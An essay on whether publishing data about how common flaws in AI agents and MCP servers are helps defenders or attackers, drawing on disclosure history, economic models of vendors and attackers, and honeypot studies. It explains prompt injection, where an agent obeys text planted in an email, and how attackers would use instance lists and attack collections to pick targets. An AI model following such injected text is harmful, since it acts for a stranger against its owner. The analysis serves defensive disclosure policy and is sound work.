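# Whether publishing data on how common AI vulnerabilities are helps defenders more than attackers

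## What vulnerability prevalence data is and why its release is disputed

Vulnerability prevalence data measures how common a security flaw is in a population of computer systems. Researchers have collected it for websites since the 1990s, and now also collect it for AI agents and the servers that give agents their tools. Each time, they must decide how much to publish, because companies can use the figures to choose what to repair and intruders can use them to choose what to attack. Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends a good deal on how detailed the figures are and on what intruders would have found out anyway.

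### AI agents and their flaws

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send messages or run code. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. A company might run one MCP server that lets its agent search the customer database and another that lets it send invoices.

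A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit that a researcher writes to show that the flaw is real. The usual remedy is a patch, which changes the program to remove the flaw. The vendor, who makes and maintains the product, writes the patch, and the operator, who runs a copy of the product, has to install it. The vendor and operator are often different organisations, and the flaw stays open on a machine until both have acted.

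Agents and their servers have the ordinary flaws of software. For example, an MCP server without a password may run its tools for anyone who connects. Agents also have a flaw of their own called prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text placed in material it reads as an instruction. An email may contain a sentence meant for the agent rather than the mailbox's owner. The model receives the owner's request and the email as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which part to obey.

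### Four levels of detail

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet and finds that 300 are open, meaning anyone can use their tools without a password. Real scans of this kind exist, but these numbers are invented. Each server runs one of three products. Product A, which has password protection off by default, runs on 400 servers, of which 240 are open. Product B runs on 350, of which 35 are open, and product C runs on 250, of which 25 are open.

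The researcher could publish only the aggregate rate, the vulnerable share of the whole population, which is 30 percent. Named rates give the share for each product, which is 60 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 10 percent for C. An instance list gives the addresses of the 300 open servers. An attack collection is a released set of working attacks, or a tool that produces or runs them. Here it would be a program that takes control of an open server's tools.

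| What the researcher publishes | What the vendor of product A learns | What the operator of an open server learns | What a customer learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rate | The problem is common, though perhaps only in rival products | A reason to check the settings | A question to put to any vendor | Nearly one server in three is open, so a search will pay |
| Named rates | Its product does six times worse than its rivals, and buyers know it | If the server runs A, it is more likely open than closed | Which product to avoid | Which product to study first |
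| Instance list | Which installations need a warning | This particular server is open | Whether a firm that holds the customer's data is exposed | Where all 300 targets are, without a search |
| Attack collection | How an intruder would proceed, and a test for the repair | A way to test the server | That the danger is practical | A working attack, without the skill or time to write one |

The named rates give customers most of the information they can use. The instance list matters most to the operators of the 300 servers, but the researcher could inform each of them privately instead. The levels in the table are also not fully separate, because anyone who has the attack program can run it across the internet and rebuild the list.

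Dan Farmer, a security researcher, had to decide what to release after testing about 2,200 internet hosts for *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (1996). In the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, he reported that up to 65 percent of 1,734 prominent hosts had significant security problems, compared with 33 percent of 469 hosts picked at random. The figure for banks was 68 percent. Farmer published these rates by type of site and withheld the hosts' names, but wondered whether naming them would have served the public better, since consumers could have complained and made better choices. According to the survey's *Footnotes*, he offered the raw data to CERT, an emergency response team, under a non-disclosure agreement, perhaps so that it could warn the sites.

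Even so, Farmer's published figures could help an attacker. The same footnotes describe a simulation in which a new flaw in one widely used file-transfer program raised the vulnerable share by 24 percentage points, while a new flaw in a popular mail program raised it by 9. These aggregates identify no owner, but someone looking for flaws could see which of the two programs was more worth searching.

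### From closed lists to deadlines

The dispute over publication began with individual flaws. Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret, or tells the vendor but never publishes it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo.

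In the late 1980s, specialists shared security flaws on closed mailing lists. Members of one, Zardoz, already disagreed about how much detail was safe to post, according to Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. Bugtraq opened in 1993 as a forum where anyone could read the details. Todd (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, told Bugtraq readers that once many attackers were using a hole, far more people should be able to work on fixes, and hoped this might cut the time to a widespread repair from years to months. By December 1994 the argument came up so often that Hartman (1994), in *full-disclosure list*, offered to set up a separate list for it. Open publication also helped 1990s hackers win acceptance as employable security experts, according to Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*.

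Formal rules followed. A policy that circulated on Bugtraq in 2000 gave vendors five working days to reply to a report but set no deadline for a fix. In 2010 Microsoft set out a policy of coordinated disclosure, under which finders report flaws privately and publication coincides with the vendor's update. Google's Project Zero, a team formed in 2014 to find unknown flaws, added a fixed limit of 90 days. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of the flaws reported under the limit before publication fell due. This comparison of two periods has no control group, and vendors may have become quicker for other reasons.

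Ninety days became a common disclosure deadline, but deadlines are now getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027. The main reason both organisations give is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find a flaw while it is still secret.

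### Pressure on vendors and help to attackers

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made an economic argument for publication. Vulnerabilities hurt users far more than they hurt the company that sold the software, so the company will tend to treat them as a public relations problem. Vendors ignored private reports, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details, until researchers began to publish full details. *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (Schneier, 2007) concludes that coordinated disclosure works only as long as researchers can still threaten to publish.

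The argument also applies well to rates published by product name. The vendor of product A loses nothing directly when a stranger empties an operator's database, and leaving password protection off by default makes the product easier to install. A private letter to the vendor changes neither fact, but the vendor may lose sales if its published rate is 60 percent and two rivals' rates are 10 percent. Operators also benefit, because few have the staff to check everything they run, and a rate for each product helps them decide what to check first.

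Secrecy can also harm defenders when attackers already know about a vulnerability. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argued that capable attackers write their own exploits whether or not researchers publish any, and that defenders cannot test their detection tools without a public exploit. McKee, whose employer sells such tools, accepted that public code also helps people who could not have written it.

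Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He cited five worms from 2001, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Each used a vulnerability for which someone had published such instructions, and some even reused the published code and file names. Patches had existed for as long as a year, but few operators had installed them. Culp concluded that publication had helped attackers without getting operators to patch. The unpatched machines are harder for Schneier to explain than the copied code, since pressure on a vendor does not protect a machine whose operator never installs the patch. However, the worms are a selected sample, because Culp did not count the published flaws that no worm ever used.

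The worry about prevalence data is that it shows attackers where to focus their effort. Writing an attack on a product takes about as much work whether 35 open servers run it or 240, so an attacker who has seen the rates for each named product will start with product A. An instance list also saves the attacker from searching for targets. The attacker can then begin the same day, while an operator has to notice the publication, work out whether it applies and find time for the repair.

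Schneier and Culp were mostly arguing about exploit details, which correspond to the attack collection. Culp had no objection to publishing which products a flaw affects, what damage it allows and how to protect against it. That position is compatible with publishing named rates, though it does not settle whether the number of vulnerable systems is safe to add. Culp's comments on diagnostic tools are closer to the question of instance lists. Culp thought it better not to build a tool if nobody could restrict it to legitimate administrators.

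Project Zero has been testing a position in between since July 2025. It names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Naming the vendor raises another problem, because the publisher may be a competitor. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), objected that Google benefits when its findings reduce confidence in rivals' products.

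### Why agents strain the old rules

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when there is one vendor to tell. But an agent product may combine a language model from one company, an application from a second and MCP servers from several more. A prompt injection can arrive through one of the servers, succeed because of how the model processes text, and cause damage through a permission the application's maker granted. Each company can plausibly blame another. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) adds that proving what caused an AI system's failure may be impossible, since the source could be training data, reused model weights or code.

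Researchers who find such flaws have trouble knowing where to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and describe AI researchers who came to them with flaws affecting several developers at once. Often the solution was to file a separate report with each developer, on forms that require different information, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Telling more companies also makes an embargo harder to keep; Project Zero has seen leaks and slower patches when vendors share its reports with third parties. Attaching a name to a vulnerability rate raises the same difficulty. If most agents built on one model fail a test, the fault may lie in the model or in the application through which most people use it.

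The other problem is that prompt injection often has no complete patch. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explained that publishing software flaws often favours defenders because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates spread it. They warned against assuming the same of AI research. Their description of software fits a missing password fairly well, but not prompt injection. When no vendor can fully remove a flaw, a 90-day deadline only postpones publication.

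Bieringer and colleagues go further, arguing that virtually all models have known weaknesses, so there is little point in collecting evidence that the weaknesses exist, and reporting should concentrate on which ones attackers exploit. This seems right for prompt injection if the only question is whether an attack can succeed. Had the invented survey asked that about the agents using each server, the answer might have been close to 1,000 out of 1,000, and readers would have learned little. The objection is weaker where systems differ. Some products lack passwords far more often than others, and agents differ in how often an injection succeeds and in what they have permission to do afterwards.

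### What it means to help defenders more

Publishing prevalence data helps defenders more than attackers if it leads to less total expected harm than withholding the data would. Total expected harm is the loss from each possible break-in multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible break-ins. It must cover a long enough period to include servers not yet installed, because a vendor who changes a default setting under pressure protects those too. It excludes other benefits of publishing, such as advances in research.

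Judging the effect of publication means comparing it with what would have happened if the researcher had stayed silent. Attackers might have learned the information anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from another attacker, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession." Defenders might also have learned it without the publication, so the comparison should account for what both sides would have known.

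In the invented survey, whether publication does less harm depends on how likely attackers are to find the weakness themselves and how many operators act on the warning. Suppose every break-in does equal damage, and attackers who know about product A and its rivals break into half of the servers still open. If the researcher withholds the named rates, 30 of the 300 operators set a password anyway and 270 servers stay open. Attackers work out the weakness themselves with probability *q*, so the expected number of break-ins is 135*q*. If the researcher publishes, attackers know for certain, but 180 operators act in time, leaving 120 servers open, of which attackers break into 60. Publication does less harm when 135*q* is greater than 60, or *q* is above about 0.44. If the operators behave more like those of 2001 and only 60 act, break-ins after publication rise to 120, and *q* has to exceed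 about 0.89 for publication to do less harm.

Much of the disagreement between Schneier and Culp is about these two quantities. Schneier thought that attackers were good at finding secret flaws and that publicity led to repairs, while Culp saw operators leave patches uninstalled for a year.

*q* also depends on the attacker, because finding out a secret takes labour and attackers differ in how much they can supply. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most those attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Farmer understood this in 1996. Anyone could learn what software a website ran by connecting to it, but Farmer still urged the survey firm Netcraft to take its searchable database of this information off the public internet.

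AI is now changing both quantities. Anthropic reports, without giving a figure, that independent rediscovery is becoming more frequent. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) describes a Linux flaw whose five-day embargo ended within hours because others had found it independently. In a message quoted in Tarreau's *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jacob Bachmeyer drew the extreme conclusion that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. More frequent rediscovery raises *q* and weakens the case for secrecy, at least for flaws in code. But Silvanovich considers it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. If so, operators have less time to act and will repair fewer servers before the attacks begin.

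## Economic models of when disclosure helps defenders

Schneier and Culp disagreed about how vendors, operators and attackers react when somebody publishes a flaw. Economists have since modelled these reactions as choices each party makes to keep its costs low or its profit high. Most of the models concern a single flaw rather than survey data, but a 2006 model of attackers explicitly includes the share of systems that are vulnerable, and the reader can infer where published rates and lists would enter the others.

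### How a vendor chooses a patch date

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, describe a vendor that knows of a flaw and must decide when to release a patch. A quick patch costs more to develop. A slow one leaves customers open to attack for longer, but the vendor bears only a fraction of their losses. If τ is the patch date, *C*(τ) the development cost, *L*(τ) the customers' losses and λ the fraction that the vendor bears, the vendor picks the date that minimises

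*C*(τ) + λ*L*(τ).

Schneier's complaint about vendors amounts to saying that they bear only a small fraction, λ, of their customers' losses. Publishing a flaw doesn't change λ, but more attackers learn about the flaw, so customers lose more with each day the vendor delays a fix, and the vendor loses more too.

An example with invented numbers shows how disclosure can speed up patching. Suppose developing a patch in τ days costs 3,600/τ thousand dollars, so a patch costs $60,000 if it takes 60 days and $120,000 if it takes 30. Customers lose a total of $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a tenth of these losses. The vendor waits as long as another day saves more in development than it adds to the vendor's share of the losses. For a secret flaw, that share is $1,000 a day, so the vendor's best release date is day 60. Making the flaw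 public raises the share to $4,000 a day and moves the best date to day 30.

Publication has halved the wait from 60 days to 30, but it has doubled the customers' losses from $600,000 to $1.2 million.

### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate disclosure

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) adds a coordinator, a body such as CERT/CC that passes reports from finders to vendors. The coordinator decides how long to keep the flaw secret and tries to minimize the total cost to everyone, while the vendor still tries to minimize only its own. In the model, the best policy is to disclose after a deadline, rather than immediately or never. The deadline should be long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

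With the numbers above, the best deadline is 30 days. The vendor gains by waiting until then, but after day 30 another day would save less than the $4,000 it costs. The vendor therefore releases the patch on the day of the deadline, and customers never face a public flaw without a patch. Development and losses together come to $420,000, against $660,000 under secrecy and $1.32 million under immediate disclosure. A 10-day deadline would cost $1.02 million, which is worse than secrecy, because the vendor would still take 30 days and the flaw would be public for 20 of them. Shorter deadlines like those that Project Zero and Anthropic have announced make sense in this model if vendors can patch more cheaply. If AI tools cut development costs to a quarter, the best deadline in the example falls to 15 days.

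*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a deadline of this kind to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers rediscover it, and operators must have time to install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. The paper argues that AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Suppose so many attackers find the flaw independently that customers lose $30,000 a day while it is still officially secret. The 30-day deadline then costs $1.02 million, and its advantage over immediate disclosure shrinks from $900,000 to $300,000.

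Publishing a flaw makes the vendor patch sooner by increasing the harm to customers. Publishing a prevalence rate that names the vendor can have the same effect by increasing λ, if buyers see the rate and go elsewhere. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 brings the patch forward to day 30 even though the flaw stays secret, and the total cost is again $420,000. This is probably the best economic argument for named rates, though it fails if the rate also leads attackers to the flaw. An aggregate rate leaves λ unchanged because it names no vendor.

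The model has one vendor, whose patch ends the losses. Agent products often involve several companies, which weakens the pressure on each to patch quickly. If four companies split the vendor's tenth of the losses equally, and any one of them could write the patch alone, each would prefer to write it after 120 days rather than 60, and would also prefer that one of the others wrote it.

### When an attack pays

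Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, modelled the attacker. A fraction *n* of all systems contain a flaw, and operators have fixed a fraction θ of those. The attacker chooses targets at random, so each attempt succeeds with probability *n*(1 − θ). Each success brings a gain ρ and each attempt costs *c*. The attacker can make at most κ attempts and must first spend *C*₀ on developing or obtaining an exploit. The expected profit from *k* attempts is therefore

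*k*[ρ*n*(1 − θ) − *c*] − *C*₀.

Every attempt adds the same amount, so an attacker who starts at all will continue to the limit κ. The attack pays when

κ[ρ*n*(1 − θ) − *c*] > *C*₀.

The condition printed in the paper has ρ outside the bracket, which would multiply the cost of each attempt by the gain from a success. The version here follows from the paper's profit function.

For example, an attacker might pay $2,000 for an exploit, make 1,000 attempts at $1 each and gain $10 from each success. The attack is profitable when *n*(1 − θ), the share of systems that have the flaw and haven't fixed it, exceeds 0.30. If 40 percent of systems have the flaw and none have been fixed, the expected profit is $1,000.

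Now suppose a researcher publishes the 40 percent figure. Attackers who had guessed that the rate was above 30 percent would have attacked anyway, so publication adds only those who had guessed lower. Publication can also deter attackers. If the researcher had found a rate of 20 percent, an attacker who expected 35 percent would have learned that the attack loses money. Operators remove the incentive to attack once they fix a quarter of the vulnerable systems, because that lowers the rate from 40 to 30 percent. If AI cut the cost of the exploit to zero, the threshold would fall to 10 percent and operators would have to fix three quarters of the vulnerable systems.

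The four levels of detail change different terms in this condition. An aggregate rate corrects the attacker's estimate of *n*. A named rate lets the attacker use the weakest product's rate instead of the average, if outsiders can tell which systems run that product. An instance list lets the attacker target systems known to be vulnerable instead of choosing at random, so every attempt succeeds unless the operator has already acted. An attack collection reduces *C*₀. The table shows these effects for the same attacker, assuming that 40 percent of all systems and 60 percent of those running the weakest product are vulnerable, and that the list has at least 1,000 entries.

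| What the attacker has | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Profit before any repairs | Share of vulnerable targets that operators must fix to end the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rate | 0.40 | $1,000 | 25% |
| Named rate for the weakest product | 0.60 | $3,000 | 50% |
| Instance list | 1.00 | $7,000 | 70% |
| Aggregate rate and a free exploit | 0.40 | $3,000 | 75% |
| Instance list and a free exploit | 1.00 | $9,000 | 90% |

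The instance list makes the most difference when the flaw is rare. If only 2 percent of systems had it, random attempts would lose this attacker $2,800, so the flaw's rarity would protect the few vulnerable systems. With a list of those systems, the attacker makes $7,000, as before. All of this assumes that attackers cannot cheaply check a target before they attack it. Where they can, as with a missing password on a public server, they can build the list themselves, and publication saves them less.

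The value of the target also matters. If a success were worth $100 instead of $10, perhaps because the agent can make payments, the attack would be profitable at any rate above 3 percent. A survey result of either 20 or 40 percent would then not change the attacker's decision, though it might still change the operators'.

### Many attackers with different costs

A model with a single attacker who already knows about the flaw omits the main effect of publishing it, which is to inform other attackers. Arora and colleagues extend the model to *N* attackers, a fraction *m* of whom know about the flaw. Exploits cost some attackers more than others, because some are good programmers and others depend on tools that someone else wrote. The number of attempts is *Nm*κ*F*, where *F* is the share of attackers whose exploit costs less than the attack would return.

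Suppose there are 100 attackers like the one above, half of whom know of the flaw, and their costs for the exploit are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. With 40 percent of systems vulnerable, the attack returns $3,000 before the cost of the exploit, so 30 percent of the informed attackers go ahead. These 15 attackers make 1,000 attempts each, and 6,000 of the 15,000 attempts succeed. If someone then publishes the flaw, all 100 attackers learn of it. If operators do nothing, 30 attackers go ahead and successes double to 12,000. If operators fix a quarter of the vulnerable systems, the return drops to $2,000 and 20 attackers make 20,000 attempts, of which 6,000 succeed, the same number as before publication.

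Break-ins then return to their old level, even though attempts are up by a third. A rise in attempts after publication is therefore weak evidence that publication did harm, unless one also knows how many targets were still vulnerable.

AI affects this balance in two opposite ways. If it makes exploits free, all 50 informed attackers would attack under secrecy and break into 20,000 systems, and operators would have to fix half of the vulnerable systems, rather than a quarter, for publication to do no worse. But if AI also lets 90 of the 100 attackers find the flaw unaided, publication informs only ten more, and operators need to fix only a tenth. The model does not establish which effect is larger.

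Arora and colleagues expected attacks to jump after a flaw was published and then decline as operators took precautions. A patch could cause a similar jump, because it reveals the flaw to attackers who had not heard of it and helps them write an exploit. They judged the theory inconclusive, however, and turned to records of real attacks. The model also leaves out some important factors, including competition between attackers for the same machine.

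### What attackers can find out for themselves

The share of attackers who already know about a flaw is hard to observe. In a 2004 article, Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton administration, tried to explain when that share is likely to be high. The article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two conflicting slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from wartime.

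Swire's model classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. It supports the open-source view, that information should be public, when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the military view, which favors secrecy, when it mainly helps attackers. Swire calls the case where disclosure helps both sides a great deal "information sharing", and the case where it helps neither much the "public domain".

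*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) argues that computers differ from forts because attackers can try to break into a computer again and again. The paper gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but everyone that trespasser talks to will then walk around it. Attackers can easily test mass-market software many times and tell each other the results, so secrets about it do not last. Concealment works better when each attack is like a first attack, for example if the defender keeps moving the pits. It also works for surveillance, since an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing about it.

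This reasoning suggests that withholding the names of vulnerable installations should protect more than withholding the names of weak products, except where a scan from outside can reveal the weakness. Anyone can download a popular MCP server and attack a private copy repeatedly without its vendor noticing, so attackers will probably learn which products are weak anyway. It is harder to learn what tools a particular company has connected to its agent and what the agent is allowed to do with them, because an attacker has to probe that company's system, where repeated attempts may attract attention.

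Swire also concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many independent users, no effective way to reach only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can order them to act. The operators of MCP servers fit this description quite well, which supports telling them publicly that a product is often insecure. It does not support publishing a list of individual servers, because a researcher who has a server's address can often warn its operator privately.

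In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack praised a draft of Swire's article but thought it underrated how hard it is to estimate what attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will wrongly assume that attackers need weeks to work something out. Shostack also disputed Swire's claim that open-source advocates implicitly assume attackers know everything relevant, much as the strongest version of efficient market theory assumes that share prices reflect all information, public or not. He replied that the advocates need only assume that attackers know enough. Whether they do depends on how well information moves through underground markets, which outsiders cannot easily judge. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and added that if they can manage with partial information, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

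In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) model whether a flaw is found first by a researcher, who would report it, or a criminal, who would exploit it. Each person chooses which system to examine, and only closed systems are costly to examine. Among people examining the same system, the chance of being first depends on skill. Skill has the same distribution in both groups, but criminals usually gain more from a flaw than researchers do.

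The result is a form of adverse selection, in which closed systems attract a larger share of criminals. If examining a closed system costs $5,000, a researcher who would earn $3,000 for reporting a flaw stays away, while a criminal who could make $50,000 goes ahead whenever the chance of being first is better than one in ten. Park and Park prove that, with enough people searching, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The number of searchers need not be large, because if an average of five out of many potential searchers choose a system, the probability that nobody examines it is below 1 percent. The proof requires some researchers who can examine open systems at no cost, and it does not immediately extend to the case where everyone pays a little.

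The model supports letting outsiders test AI agents and publishing test methods that make honest research cheaper. It supports publishing the list of agents that failed more weakly, because it counts a success for defenders whenever a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw first. It leaves out unpatchable flaws and operators who ignore patches.

### Whether defenders can use the information

Shevlane and Dafoe focus mainly on that last gap, comparing AI research with other fields whose findings can cause harm. They noticed that AI researchers on both sides of the argument borrowed from software security. When OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure". One of two students who rebuilt the model objected that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month.

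Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about such comparisons applied to both sides. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from relying on the useful habit of recognising each other by voice. They also cited physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. They tentatively concluded that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

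Their examples mostly concern people who use AI as a weapon, whereas prevalence data concerns flaws in AI systems, so the conclusion does not transfer directly to agents either. Prompt injection does resemble the master key, since an agent is useful partly because it can act on what it reads. It is better to consider separately how each factor in their framework applies to the different levels of detail.

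Publication helps attackers less when they could easily discover the same information themselves. An attacker who tests 100 random servers can estimate a true rate of 30 percent to within about nine percentage points, 19 times out of 20, so publishing an aggregate rate gives a competent attacker little. Named rates take more work to reproduce. An instance list requires a scan of the whole population, but one group can do the scan and share it with others. Working attacks take the most skill to reproduce. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against one version of this argument, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing anyway, and advise researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

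Published data helps attackers only if they can use it. To exploit a figure for how common a vulnerability is, an attacker needs both targets and an exploit. A list of vulnerable systems helps people who have an exploit but no targets, and a collection of attacks helps people who have targets but no exploit. Ready-made code also helps attackers with very little skill. Releasing a list and a matching attack together would give attackers both targets and an exploit, even if each release seemed tolerable alone.

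Defensive findings can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a detector of machine-written news whose developers could use it to select articles it would miss. Similarly, attackers could use a table of how often each defence stops prompt injection to choose which agents to target. A public collection of attacks also lets anyone practise against a defence before encountering it.

A warning is redundant if there is only one obvious form of misuse and everybody has heard of it. An aggregate rate of nearly 100 percent for prompt injection is close to redundant in this sense. Named rates give buyers information they could not easily measure themselves. A list of individual open servers mainly gives operators information they could find by checking their own settings but haven't, which may still be valuable.

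Attack collections help people working on a solution the most, because researchers can use them to build defences and compare the results. An aggregate rate may attract money and attention to a problem, and named rates direct a vendor's engineers to it. An instance list is almost no use to someone designing a better defence.

*Whether a solution exists* matters most for instance lists. A list of servers without passwords becomes less useful to attackers each time an operator sets one. A list of agents that follow injected instructions could stay accurate for years, so it would keep helping attackers while defenders could add only partial protection. The lack of a solution matters less for named rates if products differ and customers can switch to a safer one.

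*The effort of distributing a fix.* Sometimes one company can fix a vulnerability for all its customers by changing an agent it runs on its own computers. Publishing a vulnerability rate that names the company puts pressure on the party that can make the fix. When thousands of operators run their own copies, each has to apply the fix, and the researcher has to reach them individually.

These factors favour publishing named rates over instance lists in most cases, though mainly for flaws that somebody can fix. The case for publishing attack collections is less clear, because they help the least skilled attackers most, but researchers also use them to build defences.

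### Giving defenders a head start

Researchers can also vary who receives the information first. Shevlane and Dafoe mention circulating some knowledge or tools only among scientists, and Landolt and colleagues use a game to study a similar choice about releasing AI models. In the game, a laboratory has a new model that finds and exploits software flaws better than the last one. The laboratory can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it from both sides.

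Each round of the game lasts one week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Operators then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is released. Each side's AI model determines the chance that a step succeeds in a given week.

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could find flaws. At the rates estimated for this model, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find and exploit a flaw, while a defender needs about 10 weeks to release a patch. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks. Early access therefore lets the defender finish first on average, although each step of the defender's work was already more likely to succeed than the attacker's.

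When the model available to both sides improved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's total loss barely changed. Giving the defender a 24-week head start, the best length in the main calculation, brought the frequency back down to 0.27 and reduced the loss by about a quarter.

These figures depend on weak inputs. Landolt and colleagues had one language model play five experts and estimate the weekly success rates from test results, rather than measuring the rates. They also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Their results still favored early access when they varied the estimates, and it was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations, but the 24-week figure should not be taken literally.

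The same reasoning applies, more loosely, to attack collections and instance lists. Vendors and operators who receive them early can begin repairs while attackers have to find the targets and write the exploits themselves. This assumes the recipients keep them secret and a repair is possible. For prompt injection, the defender in the game might never release a patch, so a head start would help only if operators used it to restrict what their agents can do.

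## What vendors and attackers do after a vulnerability is published

The economic models require measurements of how much sooner vendors patch a flaw once it is public and how many attacks operators face in the meantime. Economists estimated both using records from the early 2000s. More recent evidence comes mainly from security companies' counts of the flaws attackers use, and from a few incidents in which AI shortened the time between a hint of a flaw and an attack.

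### How quickly vendors patch

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested their model of the vendor's choice on 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003, which gave 1,429 pairs of a vulnerability and an affected vendor. They found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1 percent chance each day of patching a secret flaw and a 2.5 percent chance of patching a public one, disclosure would raise its chance of patching within 30 days from 26 to 53 percent. The researchers estimated that instant disclosure brings a patch forward by about 35 days.

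This supports Schneier's view that vendors respond to publicity, although customers can still lose more overall, as in the earlier example.

Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. A coordinator's involvement may influence vendors, but CERT/CC chose which flaws to handle and may have chosen ones that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. Two kinds of selection also affect the main result, and they push the estimate in opposite directions. Finders sometimes publish because a vendor has ignored them for months, which makes public flaws look slow to fix. Other flaws become public because attackers are already using them, and vendors would have hurried to fix those even without the publicity.

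A blogger reanalysed the economists' released data in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). In a simple plot, public flaws stayed unpatched longer than private ones, the opposite of the 2010 result. The blogger suggested that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. Timing could also produce this pattern, because a flaw that its vendor patches within a week has little time to become public first.

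To allow for severity, the blogger fitted a statistical model (a Cox model) and concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws take 35 percent longer on average, or 63 percent longer in a later version. That would agree with the 2010 paper, but the printed output seems to mean the reverse. A positive coefficient in a Cox model normally means that patches come sooner. On that reading, the positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source products make sense, and the averaged coefficient for private disclosure means that vendors released patches for private flaws at a rate about 35 percent higher.

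The average also hides a reversal between 2002 and 2003. The printed coefficients imply that, for a flaw of average severity, the patch rate for private flaws was about 2.8 times the rate for public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Shape of Code calls the averaging "hand waving" and the model's fit very poor. The reanalysis therefore does not confirm the 2010 result, but it is too rough to overturn it.

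### Attacks on 14 decoy computers

In the 2006 paper that modelled the attacker's profit, Arora and colleagues also studied real attacks, using records from 14 honeypots. These are decoy systems set up to record attacks, and because they have no legitimate users, almost any traffic that reaches them is suspicious. The honeypots ran Windows, Linux and other operating systems, and the records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

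The economists picked 328 flaws at random from a public database of about 6,000 and searched the traffic for known signs of an attack on each. They classed a flaw as secret before it was published, as published while it was public without a patch, and as patched once a patch existed. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked during the study.

On a simple average, each honeypot received 0.55 attacks a day per secret flaw, 0.45 per published flaw and 0.07 per patched flaw. Taken at face value, these surprising figures imply that publishing a flaw reduces attacks and patching it almost ends them.

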